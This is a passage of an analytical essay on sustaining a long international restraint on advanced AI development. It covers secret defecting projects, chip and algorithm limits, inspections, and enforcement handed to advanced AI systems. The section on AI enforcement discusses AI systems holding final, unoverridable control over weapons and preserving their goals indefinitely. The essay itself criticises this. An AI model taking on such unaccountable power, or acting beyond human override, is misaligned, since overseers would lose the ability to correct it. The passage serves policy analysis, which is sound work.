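This part of the scenario was disputed internally while it was being written, and *Additional research for Plan A* still describes it as substantially uncertain. One reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years for work that the open companies would have finished in about one year. The answer was that the secret project would have far less computing power, and that the time it needs also depends on how many new methods leak to it.

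Another reader compared the hidden chips with human brains. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, Carlsmith's central figure, 1.5 million H100s could match the computing power of more than a million brains. At 40% of their peak speed, they could do the computation of a human lifetime of learning in about half an hour. The project replied that this is a reason to hold algorithms back, as Plan A does, because new methods, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. The reader also asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. Inspections of declared data centres could not prevent that.

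The model estimates how soon a secret project could overtake everyone, but defecting from a long reflection would take much less. With 500,000 H100s, a state could train the equivalent of a 10²⁷ FLOP model in about two months. If the restraint began when the best model took 10²⁹ FLOP, matching that model with the same chips would take 16 years with unchanged methods, and far less time if published methods kept improving. Tracking 98.5% of chips is therefore a weak defence against a great power that prepared in advance. It works much better against small states, firms and private groups, which would have to buy their chips after the controls began.

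### Slowing methods and chips together

The earlier estimate of when a $10 billion project would cost $1 million can show how much time each kind of limit adds. The table assumes that a cap on training is already in force, so methods improve 1.9× a year and chips 1.3×.

| Additional safeguard | Yearly fall in cost | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5× | 10 |
| Defectors pay ten times as much throughout | 2.5× | 13 |
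| Chip prices stop falling | 1.9× | 14 |
| Research limits slow methods to 1.2× a year | 1.6× | 21 |
| Research limits, and chip prices stop falling | 1.2× | 51 |

A black market that multiplied every price by ten would add less than three years of delay. Slowing one of the two trends would add four to eleven years, because the other would continue, while slowing both would add about forty. That difference is the strongest argument for including chip design and manufacturing in the research limits, as MIRI does. It also counts against Plan A as a permanent arrangement, because Plan A depends on producing more and more computing power.

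Even the bottom row covers only half a century. For restraint to last several centuries, training methods would have to almost stop improving, or training would have to remain too expensive for small groups.

### Inducements and inspections

Some provisions are meant to make states less willing to defect. Under the MIRI agreement, only members may own AI chips or the equipment to make them. In Plan A, other countries receive data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they create. In the example where the number of capable actors doubles every five years, the chance of a defection would reach 50% slightly less than five years later if an inducement halved each actor's willingness to defect. These inducements also suit states much better than an extremist group or a scientist who wants to be famous.

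The chance of being stopped depends on inspection and enforcement. Scher and colleagues propose permanent inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Members could respond to a confirmed breach with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facility. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, and the others could use that time to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky went further in his essay and urged governments to fear a war less than a violation of the ban. Attacks work best against a few large buildings, so the threat of attack would become a weaker deterrent as the cluster needed for training shrank.

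Powers like these can be abused. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power and centralize AI development. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestrained race would concentrate power more, since perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable for the next few decades but less reassuring over centuries, when people who would abuse the inspectorate would have many chances to gain control of it.

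### Enforcement by advanced AI

Plan A eventually removes people from enforcement. It supposes that by about 2040, after years of work by AI systems as able as the best human researchers, governments will be confident that some systems are fully aligned, meaning that their goals reliably match what people intend. Governments then give those systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI system would refuse to launch missiles for someone who had seized power. Alexander argues that delay then becomes much safer, because broken agreements and secret projects are failures of people, and that humanity could safely wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if the systems advised it.

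Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that such an arrangement could last far longer than any human institution. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can.) Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want other things. An AI system can store its goals as digital data, keep copies in many places and compare the copies to correct errors. If each of ten sites had an independent 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the remaining sites replaced any lost copies, the chance of losing all ten in one year would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

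The systems would also have to apply the stored goals to situations that nobody foresaw. They could consult a preserved copy of the original system on how to interpret an instruction, and restart from an earlier state if their judgement began to shift. The remaining threats would come from outside. Finnveden and colleagues think that if most of the world's economic and military powers founded such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this is technically feasible, which is a separate question from whether anyone should do it.

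Of the proposals discussed here, only this one could plausibly bring the hazard close to zero and keep it there. In the example where the number of actors keeps doubling, the cumulative chance of a defection is 2.5% by year 15 and 97.5% by year 50. If an institution of this kind took over in year 15 and worked perfectly, the chance would stay at 2.5%.

This safeguard would undermine much of what the reflection is meant to protect. People are supposed to spend the period discovering that some of their present views are wrong, but an enforcer that nobody can overrule would preserve the founders' mistakes along with their rules. Keeping ten copies protects the instructions against accidents, but any mistake in the instructions would be in every copy. The founders would also have to be certain that the systems were aligned before handing over power. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone will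 know how to establish this soon, even with AI systems doing the research.

A narrower mandate would reduce the damage. The systems could be limited to preventing unrestrained training runs and the barred projects, and a large majority of humanity could keep the right to amend or dismiss them. But that right would bring back some of the risk of ending the restraint too early. If a frightened or deceived majority had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the restraint would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. The founders would have to weigh the risk that later generations wrongly end the restraint against the risk that they cannot end it when they should.

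### Ending the restraint sooner

A shorter period of restraint needs no new technology. The amount of risk it avoids depends on whether the hazard is rising or falling. The next table gives the chance of at least one defection for three of the hazards used earlier.

| Length of restraint | Constant 1% a year | Starts at 0.05% and doubles every 5 years | Starts at 1% and falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
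| 10 years | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 20 years | 18% | 5% | 12% |
| 40 years | 33% | 60% | 16% |
| 100 years | 63% | almost certain | 18% |

If the hazard is growing, ending the restraint after 20 years instead of 40 avoids most of the danger. If it is falling, nearly all the risk comes in the first decades, so ending the restraint after 40 years gains little.

Ending early has its own dangers, since people would then take irreversible steps with less thought. Let R be the chance that ending the restraint now would turn out badly, d the chance that a defection would, and h the hazard rate. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as

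yearly fall in R > h × (d − R)

Suppose ending the restraint immediately has a 30% chance of turning out badly, this chance halves with every ten years of reflection, and half of all defections turn out badly. With the doubling hazard in the table, the best time to stop is around year 22. If the hazard stayed at 0.05%, it would be around year 64. These inputs are invented, but a wide range of inputs gives an answer in decades rather than millennia, because each further decade of reflection reduces the chance of a bad ending by less, while the risk of defection continues.

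Plan A reaches a similar timescale by different reasoning. Alexander notes that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades and that the 2015 agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. He therefore wants governments to finish the work that requires the agreement within a decade or two. Waiting also prolongs other dangers that AI might help to reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Scher and colleagues are more willing to wait. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would lift the restrictions only after researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems. However, they accept that leaders may one day have to compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of ending the agreement.

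AI systems could also make a short reflection more productive. Plan A relies on billions of them working on alignment and on which values to give later systems, so that ten years would produce far more research than humanity has ever done. This should help most with technical questions. It might not speed up the parts that depend on people changing their minds, or on societies trying an idea and living with the results for a generation.

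An announced end date would give some potential defectors a reason to wait, particularly those who object to the delay more than to the rules. But everyone would also know when competition resumes, and the temptation to start early would be strongest in the last years before that date.
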